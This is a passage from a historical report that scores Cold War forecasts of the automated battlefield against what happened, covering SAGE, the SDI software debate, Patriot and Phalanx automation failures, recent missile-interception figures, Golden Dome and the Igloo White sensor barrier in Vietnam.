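# How Cold War predictions about the automated battlefield turned out

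## What was predicted and how the predictions are scored

The automated battlefield, or electronic battlefield, is the idea of a battlefield where sensors, computers and guided weapons do much of the work of soldiers. The name dates from the late 1960s, during the US war in Vietnam, but the ambition goes back to the first digital computers. From the 1950s to the 1990s, American officers, engineers and planners forecast machines that would find the enemy, pick targets, advise or replace commanders, drive vehicles and connect whole armies. Many gave dates for their predictions, and nearly all of those dates have passed.

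### Why machines instead of soldiers

The oldest reason was that the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies kept larger conventional forces in Europe than the United States and its NATO allies did. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to counter this advantage. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, calls this the first "offset strategy", which means using one side's strength to cancel a different strength on the other side. It judges that the strategy worked until the Soviet Union could absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back.

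After that the imbalance in tanks mattered again. William Perry (1997), in *Perry on Precision Strike*, recalled the problem as he saw it in 1977, when he became the Pentagon's chief of weapons development. The Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as NATO, and NATO could not expand to match it. Better technology was, in his words, "simply a necessity". According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, Soviet armour was to attack in successive layers, with the rear layers moving through any gap the front one opened, so a defender who could see and hit only the front line would lose. Perry also recalled critics' predictions that the confusion of combat would defeat the new equipment and that soldiers would find it too complicated to run and repair.

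Vietnam posed a different problem, because the enemy was hard to find. In an October 1969 speech, published as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, General William Westmoreland described an army that had plenty of firepower and helicopters but had to send out its infantry to find targets, while the enemy slipped into the jungle, over a border or underground.

These problems led to hopes that machines would do six jobs. They would defend airspace by tracking incoming bombers, and later missiles, and directing the defences against them. Sensors would replace patrols in finding the enemy on the ground. Precision-guided weapons, which correct their path towards a target after release, would hit what the sensors found. Computers would help officers and pilots make decisions, or make decisions for them. Aircraft and ground vehicles would move without crews. A network would link all of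 these, so that a sensor in one place could direct a gun in another.

The main forecasts, in order of date:

- September 1948: a schedule, with costs and staffing, for bringing digital computers into military use, in MIT's *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948).
- September 1964: a "highly automated tactical capability" in ground warfare by 1984, from the expert panel behind Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), a project of the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force.
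- May 1969: automated intelligence for the field army of 1980 to 1990, in the US Army Advanced Materiel Concepts Agency's *Automated Intelligence for the Tactical Army, 1980/90* (1969).
- October 1969: the automated battlefield in "no more than 10 years", from Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff.
- October 1983: a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" over the coming decade, in DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from the Pentagon's advanced research agency.
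- 1986: computers that "think" and missiles that can hardly miss, from the Air Force study Project Forecast II, the subject of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF in the Twenty-first Century*.
- 1989: robotic aircraft, automated attack systems and autonomous anti-tank weapons some time after 2000, from Air Force planners whose ideas Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.
- 1998: network-centric warfare, the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and weapons multiplies fighting power, from Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka.
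- 2000: a sceptic's entry. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution expected revolutionary change by 2020 in only two of 29 military technologies, computer hardware and computer software. He later graded himself, and O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, is unusually frank about the misses.

### Forecasts, targets and pitches

The people on this list had different aims. RAND's experts in 1964 had no project to defend, and their predictions were forecasts in the strict sense, best guesses about what would happen. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one of four rounds of questionnaires, with a summary of everyone's answers going out between rounds. The weapons panel gave separate dates for business as usual and for a crash programme, and then a date that allowed for how likely a crash programme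 was. The published figure was the median.

A programme target is a date or performance figure that managers set to steer or sell a project. DARPA's "coming decade" is one. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes some of the politics behind DARPA's plan. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to release new technology and let people find uses for it, but people around him did not think Washington would support such a programme. DARPA's published plan promised applications to critical defence problems.

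A sales pitch is looser than a target because the speaker isn't bound to a schedule. Westmoreland's ten-year prediction was partly a pitch. He was speaking to a friendly association of Army supporters, he asked industry for scientific and engineering help, and he made the prediction conditional on "cooperative effort". He may well have believed it too. The three kinds of prediction overlap, so sorting them takes judgement.

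Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, explained why targets and proposals tend to be optimistic. Contractors want the military to accept their proposals, the military wants the Department of Defense and Congress to support its own, and the penalties for overpromising are small.

A target date should be scored as a prediction if generals and legislators planned around it as one, whatever its author privately thought. Marshall and Meckling, who worked at RAND, treated cost estimates the same way. When a weapon cost several times its estimate, the estimator could reply that he had priced an earlier design, and he was usually right, because the design had almost always changed. They held him to the figure anyway, because planners had used it as the price of the promised performance.

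Best guesses, targets and pitches differ in how much they reveal about people's ability to foresee technology. When a technology arrives later than predicted, a best guess is direct evidence of poor foresight, but a target or pitch is weaker evidence because some of the error was deliberate. A programme that meets its target may have done so because the target brought in the money, so its success reflects some credit on the managers but less on their foresight.

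### Two scores

The first score is for timing. The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the making of it and the date it gives. The timing ratio compares the horizon with what happened:

timing ratio = (year it happened − year of the forecast) ÷ (year forecast − year of the forecast)

If an officer in 1970 forecast a machine for 1980 and it arrived in 1995, the horizon would be 10 years, the actual wait 25 years, and the ratio 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the machine arrived on time, and a ratio below 1 means it arrived early. If the machine still did not exist in 2026, 56 years after the forecast, the ratio would be at least 5.6 and rising. A forecast that gave a range, such as the Army's 1980 to 1990, has a ratio for each end. A forecast that gave no date has no ratio, and only the second score applies.

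Marshall and Meckling used much the same measure more than sixty years ago. For ten weapon systems, they divided the time each took to become operational by the time planners had first predicted. The mean ratio was 1.5 and the highest was 2.5, even though they chose dates that made the errors look as small as was reasonable. The systems were built from ideas that engineers had already tested, and they found that dates were less reliable for more ambitious projects. So 1.5 is a fair benchmark for an ordinary weapons programme of that period, and a forecast about thinking machines could have a somewhat higher ratio without being unusually poor.

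The ratio can make a shorter delay look worse when the predicted time was short, as two of the same ten systems show. One took about nine years when planners had expected six, so it was three years late and had a ratio of 1.5. Another took four years when planners had expected two, so it was only two years late but had a ratio of 2. Scores therefore need to include the number of years late as well as the ratio. When a panel reports a median date, about half of its members expect the event to come later, so a modest overrun does not count heavily against the forecast.

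The scores depend on what counts as a machine's arrival. Marshall and Meckling found "operational" hard to define, because troops can have equipment before they can do anything useful with it. Arrival here has three stages: the machine works in a test, it enters regular service, and armies use it widely in war. Suppose a machine forecast in 1970 to arrive in ten years passed a test in 1978, entered service in 1995 and saw wide use in war in 2022. Its ratios are then 0.8, 2.5 and 5.2. An enthusiast could accurately quote the first and a sceptic the last. The fairest score uses the stage the forecaster had in mind, with the other two ratios reported alongside. Westmoreland was describing how armies would fight, so a successful test does not make him right.

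Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, count a predicted technology as achieved when it reaches level 8 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. This level falls between test and service, and means that the finished system has passed its qualifying tests. They sensibly don't require use in combat, because wars break out for political reasons and an engineer who correctly foresaw a machine should not be marked down because nobody fought. Their rule suits predictions about technology, but the people who predicted the automated battlefield were also making claims about war, so this report keeps the third stage, use in combat.

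The second score is for the kind of change, because a machine can arrive on schedule but have a different effect from the one predicted. There are four possible outcomes: the machine replaced people as forecast; it helped people who kept the job; it mattered, but in a different job; or it changed little. The distinction draws partly on the work of David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT. Hathaway's *Our Robots, Ourselves*, a review of Mindell's book of the same name, quotes him on the "myth of replacement", the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell argues that automation more often makes a task more complex and redistributes the work. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, one of his examples is the Apollo programme. Planners first expected fully automated moon flights with the astronauts as passengers. The computer worked very well, but the astronauts used it to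 land the spacecraft themselves. That forecast would score well on timing, and the outcome would count as help rather than replacement.

The sceptics' predictions should be scored too. Mindell argued in the same 2015 article, from forty years of such cases, that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, partly because people would not hand control to a big company. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, now sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Mindell's history is more accurate than his forecast. O'Hanlon's sceptical forecasts were more accurate overall, but he had put robotics in his middle category, "high" change, and in 2018 he moved it up to "revolutionary". He had looked at technologies one at a time and missed the effect of putting cheap, tiny computers into everything at once. He had also been too hopeful about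 chemical and biological sensors.

### What the sample leaves out

The old forecasts that survive are mostly the famous ones. Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel proposed 58 developments and discarded 26 as unworkable or not worth having. The remaining 32 include computers for sorting intelligence and an "automated tactical capability" with battlefield computers, robot sentries and television surveillance. They also include dolphins that would scout for submarines, mass hypnosis to recruit soldiers from the enemy's population, and mind reading, which had the latest expected date. The panel can look wise or ridiculous depending on whether someone quotes only the robot sentries or only the mind reading. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complained that in most arguments on the subject, each side picks the old forecasts that suit it. Considering all of a document's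 forecasts together helps, but it cannot account for documents that were secret or that nobody kept. Gordon and Helmer noted that secrecy also hurt their weapons panel, since the experts who knew about current work could not speak freely and the others did not know about it.

The scores also leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti counted only predictions that people had made, and called this perhaps the deepest limitation of their study. In his own retrospective, O'Hanlon says he foresaw much better computers but did not adequately foresee how vulnerable to attack they would make the forces that relied on them. He now thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period.

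Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. Muehlhauser cites Gordon and Helmer's 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess program counts. Marshall and Meckling made a similar complaint about the phrase "technically feasible", which read narrowly means only that a thing breaks no law of physics, and so is useless to a planner, and read broadly cannot be refuted until someone specifies a cost and a date. "Automated battlefield" is vague too, because a lenient reader could be satisfied by a few computers at headquarters, while a strict one would want the infantry gone. Where lenient and strict readings give different scores, it is fairest to report both.

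Excluding forecasts too vague to date is a cleaner solution, but it would leave out some of the most influential people in this history. Kott and Perconti dropped Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the coming "military-technical revolution", which they considered prescient, because it gave no time horizon. Much of the 1990s argument over a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology and organisation large enough to make older ways of fighting obsolete, was also undated.

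Most of the sources and graders are American. The ten assessors in Kott and Perconti's study were all civilian US Army scientists, and O'Hanlon scored his own predictions. The Soviet Union was a serious competitor in military computing. *Cold War Computer Arms Race*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes how the Soviets drew on American technology through scientific and trade cooperation during détente and through espionage. Soviet officers presumably made forecasts too, but the sample includes too few to judge whether they were more accurate.

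## Automatic defence against bombers and missiles

Air defence was the first of the six jobs that planners tried to hand to a computer. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about three years sooner than American intelligence expected, and it already had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force, visited a radar station that autumn and found equipment left over from the Second World War. The radars were also so far apart that a bomber could slip between them at low altitude. Valley's committee worked out that a Soviet pilot would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey, which would reduce his range only a little. The only remedy in 1950 was to put many radars close together, but they would produce far more reports than people could combine while the bombers were still in the air.

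Valley therefore wanted a computer that could keep up with events. According to Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT founded to do the work, the computer makers he telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot. But MIT was already building a suitable machine, Whirlwind, for a flight simulator. In September 1950 its builders sent it radar data over a telephone line, and a passing aircraft appeared on its screen.

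### How SAGE was meant to work

The system that grew out of this demonstration was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Valley and Jay Forrester, who led the Whirlwind team, set out the design in 1953. An interception was to go like this:

1. Radars detect an aircraft. Equipment at each site turns the signals into digital code and sends them by telephone line to the nearest direction centre.
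2. The centre's computer, a 250-ton IBM machine, combines the reports of several radars into a track, a running estimate of where the aircraft is and where it is heading.
3. Air Force operators, at more than 100 consoles in each centre, watch the tracks. They point a light-sensing gun at a blip to select it, decide whether it is hostile and assign a weapon to it.
4. The computer works out a course for the interceptor and keeps sending corrections, which can go straight to the aircraft's autopilot.
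5. The pilot takes over once the bomber is within range of the fighter's own radar, chooses a weapon and fires. The autopilot then flies the fighter home, in the account given by Pocket.
6. The centre reports the result to headquarters, passes tracks to neighbouring centres and, if bombers are still coming, alerts the missile batteries.

Those batteries included BOMARC, a long-range Air Force missile that was in effect a pilotless interceptor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense* describes SAGE centres issuing orders to BOMARC sites, the Army's shorter-range Nike missiles and fighter squadrons. People on the ground still chose BOMARC's targets. Popular Electronics' *SAGE Defense Operation* (1956) promoted the whole system to its readers as a huge "electronic quarterback", but "semi-automatic" was a better description.

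### Dates, tests and cost

The design team started on the production computer in January 1953, with a target of 1 January 1955 for a complete prototype. The prototype took over from Whirlwind in the test network during 1955, so its timing ratio is between 1 and 1.5. The first direction centre opened in New Jersey on 1 July 1958, and the full network of 24 direction centres and three combat centres was in place by 1963. That is a respectable schedule, given that the engineers also had to invent a reliable computer memory. Forrester's magnetic-core memory cut maintenance on Whirlwind's memory from four hours a day to two hours a week. Each finished centre had two computers, and both were out of action together for less than four hours a year.

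The tests were encouraging. In the winter of 1955 to 1956, 50 bombers flew against Boston in eight mock raids. The Air Force and Navy sent up 62 interceptors, 24 of which succeeded. By 1957 the experimental network was guiding interceptors to their targets almost every time, as long as the number of interceptions did not exceed what it could direct at once, a limit that a real attacker would have tried to exceed.

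SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project and employed more people. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by the time the system was fully working in 1963, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles. SAGE could do nothing about ballistic missiles. It stayed in service into the 1980s but never faced an attack. Its largest effect was on the computer industry, since the contract helped turn IBM into the world's biggest computer manufacturer, and the programmers it trained had to invent much of their trade as they went.

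### Britain's 1957 White Paper

Britain's defence minister, Duncan Sandys, anticipated the shift to missiles and acted on it before the first SAGE centre opened. His Defence White Paper of April 1957 committed the government to a ground-to-air missile system that, in a passage quoted by the Royal Aeronautical Society, "will, in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command". Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through* lists four advanced fighter types among the projects the government cancelled and names one fighter that survived, the English Electric P.1.

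Money was part of the reason, as Sandys had orders to find £100 million in savings, but he also had a sound military argument. The Strath Report, a 1955 government study, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could cause 12 million civilian casualties in Britain, so fighters would have had to stop nearly every bomber to be worth having. They could not stop a ballistic missile at all.

The passage gives no date, so it has no timing ratio. On a strict reading it was wrong about the kind of change, because the Royal Air Force still flies crewed fighters 69 years later. Twelve days after publication, Sandys told the House of Commons that missiles would replace fighters gradually, over "a good number of years", and that a wide variety of roles would remain for crewed aircraft. This milder version has held up well. In February, the Air Secretary had told a member who wanted to scrap Fighter Command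 that manned bombers "will threaten us for a long time yet" (Hansard, 1957), and that has also held up well.

The strict reading is the one to score because governments planned around it, which is the test for a prediction here. Britain did not revive the cancelled fighters when the move to missiles turned out to be slow, though Fighter Command was spared until at least 1967. Canada made a similar bet two years after the White Paper, when it cancelled its Avro Arrow interceptor and relied partly on the BOMARC missile. BOMARC was out of service by the early 1970s, and crewed interceptors stayed in service longer.

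Sandys's prediction about the threat was more accurate than his prediction about pilots. Missiles became the main danger to Britain, and nobody has built a defence that could stop a large nuclear missile attack, although President Reagan called for one in 1983.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and its software

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called on scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, which critics called Star Wars.

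Missile defence had to work within tight time limits. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by a panel advising the programme, describes three chances to hit an intercontinental missile. The first is the boost phase, which lasts only several minutes, while the rocket is burning, bright and fragile. The rocket then releases a "bus" that dispenses about ten warheads, and possibly decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, may last as little as 40 seconds. Hitting missiles in the boost phase required weapons in orbit, most of which would be out of range at any given moment. With an assumed range of 2,000 kilometres, each platform could cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every missile rose from one spot, only 2.5 percent of the defending force could fire at them in time.

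Software had to detect the attack, work out where it came from and where it was going, compute the trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon, control the weapons and check whether each shot had worked. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* plan of the same year had already said that missile defence would need almost complete automation.

David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than 20 years of research on software engineering, agreed in 1985 to serve on the programme's panel on battle-management computing. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), in the *New York Times*, reported that he was one of nine members and was paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. He was an unusual critic because he had worked on software for military aircraft and had no objection to weapons research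 as such.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts from a difference between software and other engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge produces a small change in the strain, so engineers can test some loads and trust the ones in between. A program has an enormous number of distinct states and no such smoothness. It can work in a million cases and fail in the next one. Programmers get round this by testing, using the program and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas gave six reasons why they could not do that here:

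- The programmers must make assumptions about the enemy's warheads and decoys, and the enemy can change them on the day.
- The attack will knock out parts of the network in ways nobody can predict. Software had coped with damage only where failures were rare, independent and of a familiar kind.
- Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before the war it is for.
- That war will be over too quickly for anyone to repair the program. In Vietnam, programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.
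- The computations have absolute deadlines, and nobody can know the worst-case workload in advance.
- The software will be larger than any before it, and many of its parts will change independently.

The builders of the SDI software would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded. This is a weaker claim than saying the software would fail, but *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) explained why it was enough. Reagan wanted to remove the fear of nuclear weapons, and a country that cannot trust its defences has to keep its own missiles as a deterrent.

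He also wrote essays on artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proofs of correctness, and he expected none of these methods to rescue the project. Better tools weaken some of his points, especially the last. They do much less to weaken the first, because a proof shows that a program does what its specification requires, and nobody can write a correct specification of decoys that the enemy has never shown.

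### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, reported that December. It concluded that the computers and software could be built with technologies that engineers could develop "within the next several years". The panel still accepted much of Parnas's argument. It wrote of "inflexible limits" on how complex and reliable software could be, and agreed that there could be no full-scale test short of war.

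The contractors the panel heard from had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as something to add later, at less than five percent of the cost. They also tended to assume a central file that tracked every object in the sky. The panel instead proposed loosely linked battle groups that could fight on their own and use information from the others only when it arrived. It estimated that tight coordination, such as keeping two weapons from firing at one target, improved performance by only about 20 percent in certain cases. Without most of that coordination, engineers could test the system in pieces. The panel compared this with America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested all together either. If missiles hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how a whole force would do, because a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault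 in the next.

This is a good reply to Parnas's worries about size and damage, but a weaker one to his worry about the enemy. Battle groups that share software also share its assumptions about decoys, so a wrong assumption would make them all fail at once. The calculation that works for missiles would then give a result that is much too optimistic.

The two sides also had different goals in mind. Parnas was judging Reagan's promise to make missiles obsolete. The panel forecast a defence for 2000 to 2010 good enough that no Soviet planner could be "reasonably assured" of a successful attack, a much lower standard that a defence with many bugs could meet.

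The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in 1988 that a software fault might well make the defence fail catastrophically. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disputed this. The head of one Air Force research centre expected "absolutely amazing" battle-management demonstrations within a few years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, but that forecast is too vague to check.

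SDI "never came close to achieving its ambitious goals", according to The War Zone's news article *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which blames technical problems and high costs, particularly for the delays to the orbiting weapons. Nobody wrote the complete software, so the dispute over whether it would have worked was never settled. Parnas correctly predicted that nuclear weapons would "remain a potent threat", but the hardware and the budget might have made that true even if the software had worked. The Eastport forecast has a timing ratio of at least 2.7 for the near end of its range and 1.6 for the far end, and both are still rising. In fairness to the panel, it was describing what a funded programme could deliver, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

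### Where machines did take over the firing

Full automation arrived on a smaller scale. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a fast-firing gun with its own radar, built to hit missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. In automatic mode it searches, picks a target, fires and checks the result without a sailor's involvement, though a sailor can stop it. Leaving it on standby and leaving it in automatic mode both soon proved risky. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on the USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*.

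Patriot, the Army's main air-defence missile since the 1980s, also has an automatic mode, in which the computer engages hostile tracks unless an operator stops it. It was first used in war in 1991, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the Gulf War. The Army at first claimed success against about 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50 percent over Israel, then lowered the figures to 70 and 40. Congress's auditors reviewed the records in 1992 and found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. That low figure partly reflects the Army's poor data, but it leaves the original claim with little support.

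One failure that year could have come from Parnas's essays. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact value in binary arithmetic, and the computer cut it short, losing about 0.000000095 of a second at every count. After 100 hours without a restart, the count had reached 3.6 million and the error was:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

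The clock in the Patriot missile-defence system drifted as it ran, and after 100 hours it was off by about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than 500 metres. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which had been running for about 100 hours, looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky and never fired. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli users had noticed the drift two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The fault showed up only in prolonged use, and programmers could fix it only because the war lasted longer than one salvo.

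During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy jet. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* summarises the inquiries, which found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly and that the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. A Pentagon advisory board later recommended giving Patriot operators more control, a rare case of a military deliberately returning control of an automated system to its crew.

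Automation has had fewer such problems against short-range rockets. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, which nobody could do by hand in the seconds available. A crew still supervises the firing. The job suits a machine because hardly anything friendly flies like a rocket, whereas Patriot made its worst errors in airspace it shared with friendly aircraft.

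### The interception figures of 2025 and 2026

Patriot and similar systems have improved greatly since 1991. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israel's defence establishment reported stopping 86 percent of them and 99 percent of the drones, according to Calcalist's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*. The United States helped with the defence. The share of missiles stopped was higher at first, at 90 to 95 percent. Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield* describes Iran switching to smaller daytime waves from more launch sites, aimed at cities far apart. Parnas's first point was that an enemy would adapt in this way.

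The war with Iran that began in early 2026 was a bigger test. *The Eroding Shield* (2026), from JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close ties with Israel, put the share of Iranian missiles and drones intercepted at over 90 percent and credited linked warning systems, shared sensors and years of preparation. The United Arab Emirates reported that in the first week it destroyed 190 of 205 ballistic missiles, with 13 falling into the sea and two landing in the country, and intercepted 1,110 of 1,184 drones (The National, 2026). *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the think tank CSIS, more cautiously gave a range of 80 to 90 percent for some Gulf states, noted that the United States had not verified it, and added that Ukraine's best rates are similar.

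These figures are governments' reports of their own success, and they will probably be revised down somewhat, as the 1991 figures were. But the improvement is too large to be explained by miscounting. If the Emirates had failed to stop most of those missiles, people on the ground would have noticed.

Achieving these rates took many interceptors. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* estimated that stopping the 165 missiles detected over the Emirates in the first two days took roughly 410 interceptors, assuming an average of 2.5 per missile. The Jerusalem Post cited a JINSA estimate that the Emirates and Kuwait had used about 75 percent of their Patriot stocks, and Bahrain 87 percent. Crewed fighters and helicopters shot down many of the drones, which is further evidence against the strict reading of the 1957 White Paper.

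Friendly fire also recurred on the morning of 2 March, when Kuwaiti defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, as CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced. It is unclear whether automation played any part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which would make it a pilot's mistake. President Trump blamed Patriot missiles fired by Kuwaiti forces, as MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait* reports.

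An interception rate of 90 percent is excellent against conventional warheads but would be catastrophic against nuclear ones. Fifteen of the 205 missiles got past the Emirates' interceptors, and the Strath Report estimated that just ten hydrogen bombs would cause 12 million casualties.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield, which he soon named Golden Dome, to protect the United States against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and promised it in about three years. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029.

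The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of that would go on interceptors in orbit, because of the geometry that the Eastport panel described in 1985. Interceptors must reach a rising missile within three to five minutes, so they have to orbit low, where they keep moving away from the launch sites and last only about five years. CBO estimated that hitting ten missiles at once would take 20 interceptors within reach, and that keeping 20 within reach at all times would take 7,800 in orbit. About a quarter of one percent of the force would therefore be within reach at any time, roughly a tenth of the share the Eastport panel assumed. Rockets have become far cheaper since the 1980s, but launches make up less than five percent of the cost of this layer, so cheaper launches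 would not reduce it much. Russia or China could still overwhelm the whole system.

General Chance Saltzman, the Space Force's chief, has said he is confident that American industry can solve the technical problems. Lamb and Grego (2026) disagree in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The hardware is at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of components by August 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

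The programme has meanwhile become smaller. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, set out two stages in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing defences to protect against a surprise strike on the national leadership or an attack by a "rogue nation". A stage using newer technology would follow by 2035. Funding is uncertain because the Senate's majority leader has indicated that Congress is unlikely to pass the next large instalment. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without more money.

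The narrower aim is easier to justify than the original one, because stopping a few missiles from a small country is a far simpler software problem than stopping a Soviet salvo, and the defences that would be used have now been debugged during two wars. But nobody has used them against long-range nuclear missiles with serious decoys, and Parnas's objection still applies to that case.

### Scores

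The ratios below use 2026 as the closing year where the event has not happened.

| Forecast | Date given | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE prototype computer (1953) | January 1955 | Ratio 1 to 1.5; regular service in 1958, never used in war | Helped people who kept the job; mattered more to the computer industry |
| Missiles to replace Britain's fighters (1957) | None | No ratio; not so after 69 years | Helped people who kept the job |
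| Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete (1983) | None | No ratio; not so after 43 years | Changed little |
| Parnas: nobody will be able to trust the SDI software (1985) | Never | Stands after 41 years, but nobody built the system | Correctly expected little change |
| Eastport: a defence that leaves an attacker unsure of success (1985) | 2000 to 2010 | Ratio at least 2.7 and 1.6, rising | Changed little so far |
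| Golden Dome (2025) | About 2028 | Ratio 3.3 if the 2035 date holds, for a smaller system | Too early to score |

SAGE was the only entry that did about as well on timing as an ordinary weapons programme, for which Marshall and Meckling's mean ratio was 1.5. It was also the only one whose engineers had demonstrated the central idea with a real radar and computer before anyone set the date.

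## Sensors that would find every enemy: the electronic battlefield

In 1966, scientists proposed a sensor barrier against North Vietnam. They had no working demonstration like SAGE's, but they gave a date for the barrier because its parts looked nearly ready.

North Vietnam supplied its war in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and footpaths through the jungle of southern Laos. American bombing of the North had not stopped the traffic, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted an alternative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) traces the idea of a barrier to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, who suggested a 160-mile line of minefields, ditches and barbed wire in January 1966. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would take six or seven divisions to secure the ground and up to 48 months to finish the barrier.

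McNamara then turned to JASON, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed a barrier that would rely mainly on sensors and mines dropped from aircraft. Deitchman recalls in *An Insider's Account* that he and five JASON members worked out the basic scheme in one afternoon at a girls' school. The group reported that the barrier needed only "currently available or nearly available components" and "could perhaps be installed by a year or so from go-ahead".

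As *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's official history, recounts, the scientists warned that North Vietnam could trick the sensors, sweep the mines, build shelters, bring up anti-aircraft guns and find routes that had no sensors, and North Vietnam did all five.

The October 1966 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put the cost of the barrier at about $1 billion and set aside 10,000 to 20,000 troops for it. Senior officers were unconvinced. A note to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* quotes one objector who doubted that the barrier "would impede infiltration, even initially". Time's *Alarm Belt* reports that McNamara himself conceded to the press that "no obstacle system can stop the infiltration of personnel or supplies".

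The go-ahead came on 15 September 1966, with a target date exactly a year later. *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), an Air Force report written during the war, dates the start of operations to 1 December 1967. That was 14 and a half months after the go-ahead, compared with a prediction of "a year or so", which gives a timing ratio of about 1.2. If arrival means the first full bombing campaign to use the sensors, in November 1968, the ratio is about 2.2. Either ratio is respectable for a system that still needed a good deal of engineering after the go-ahead.

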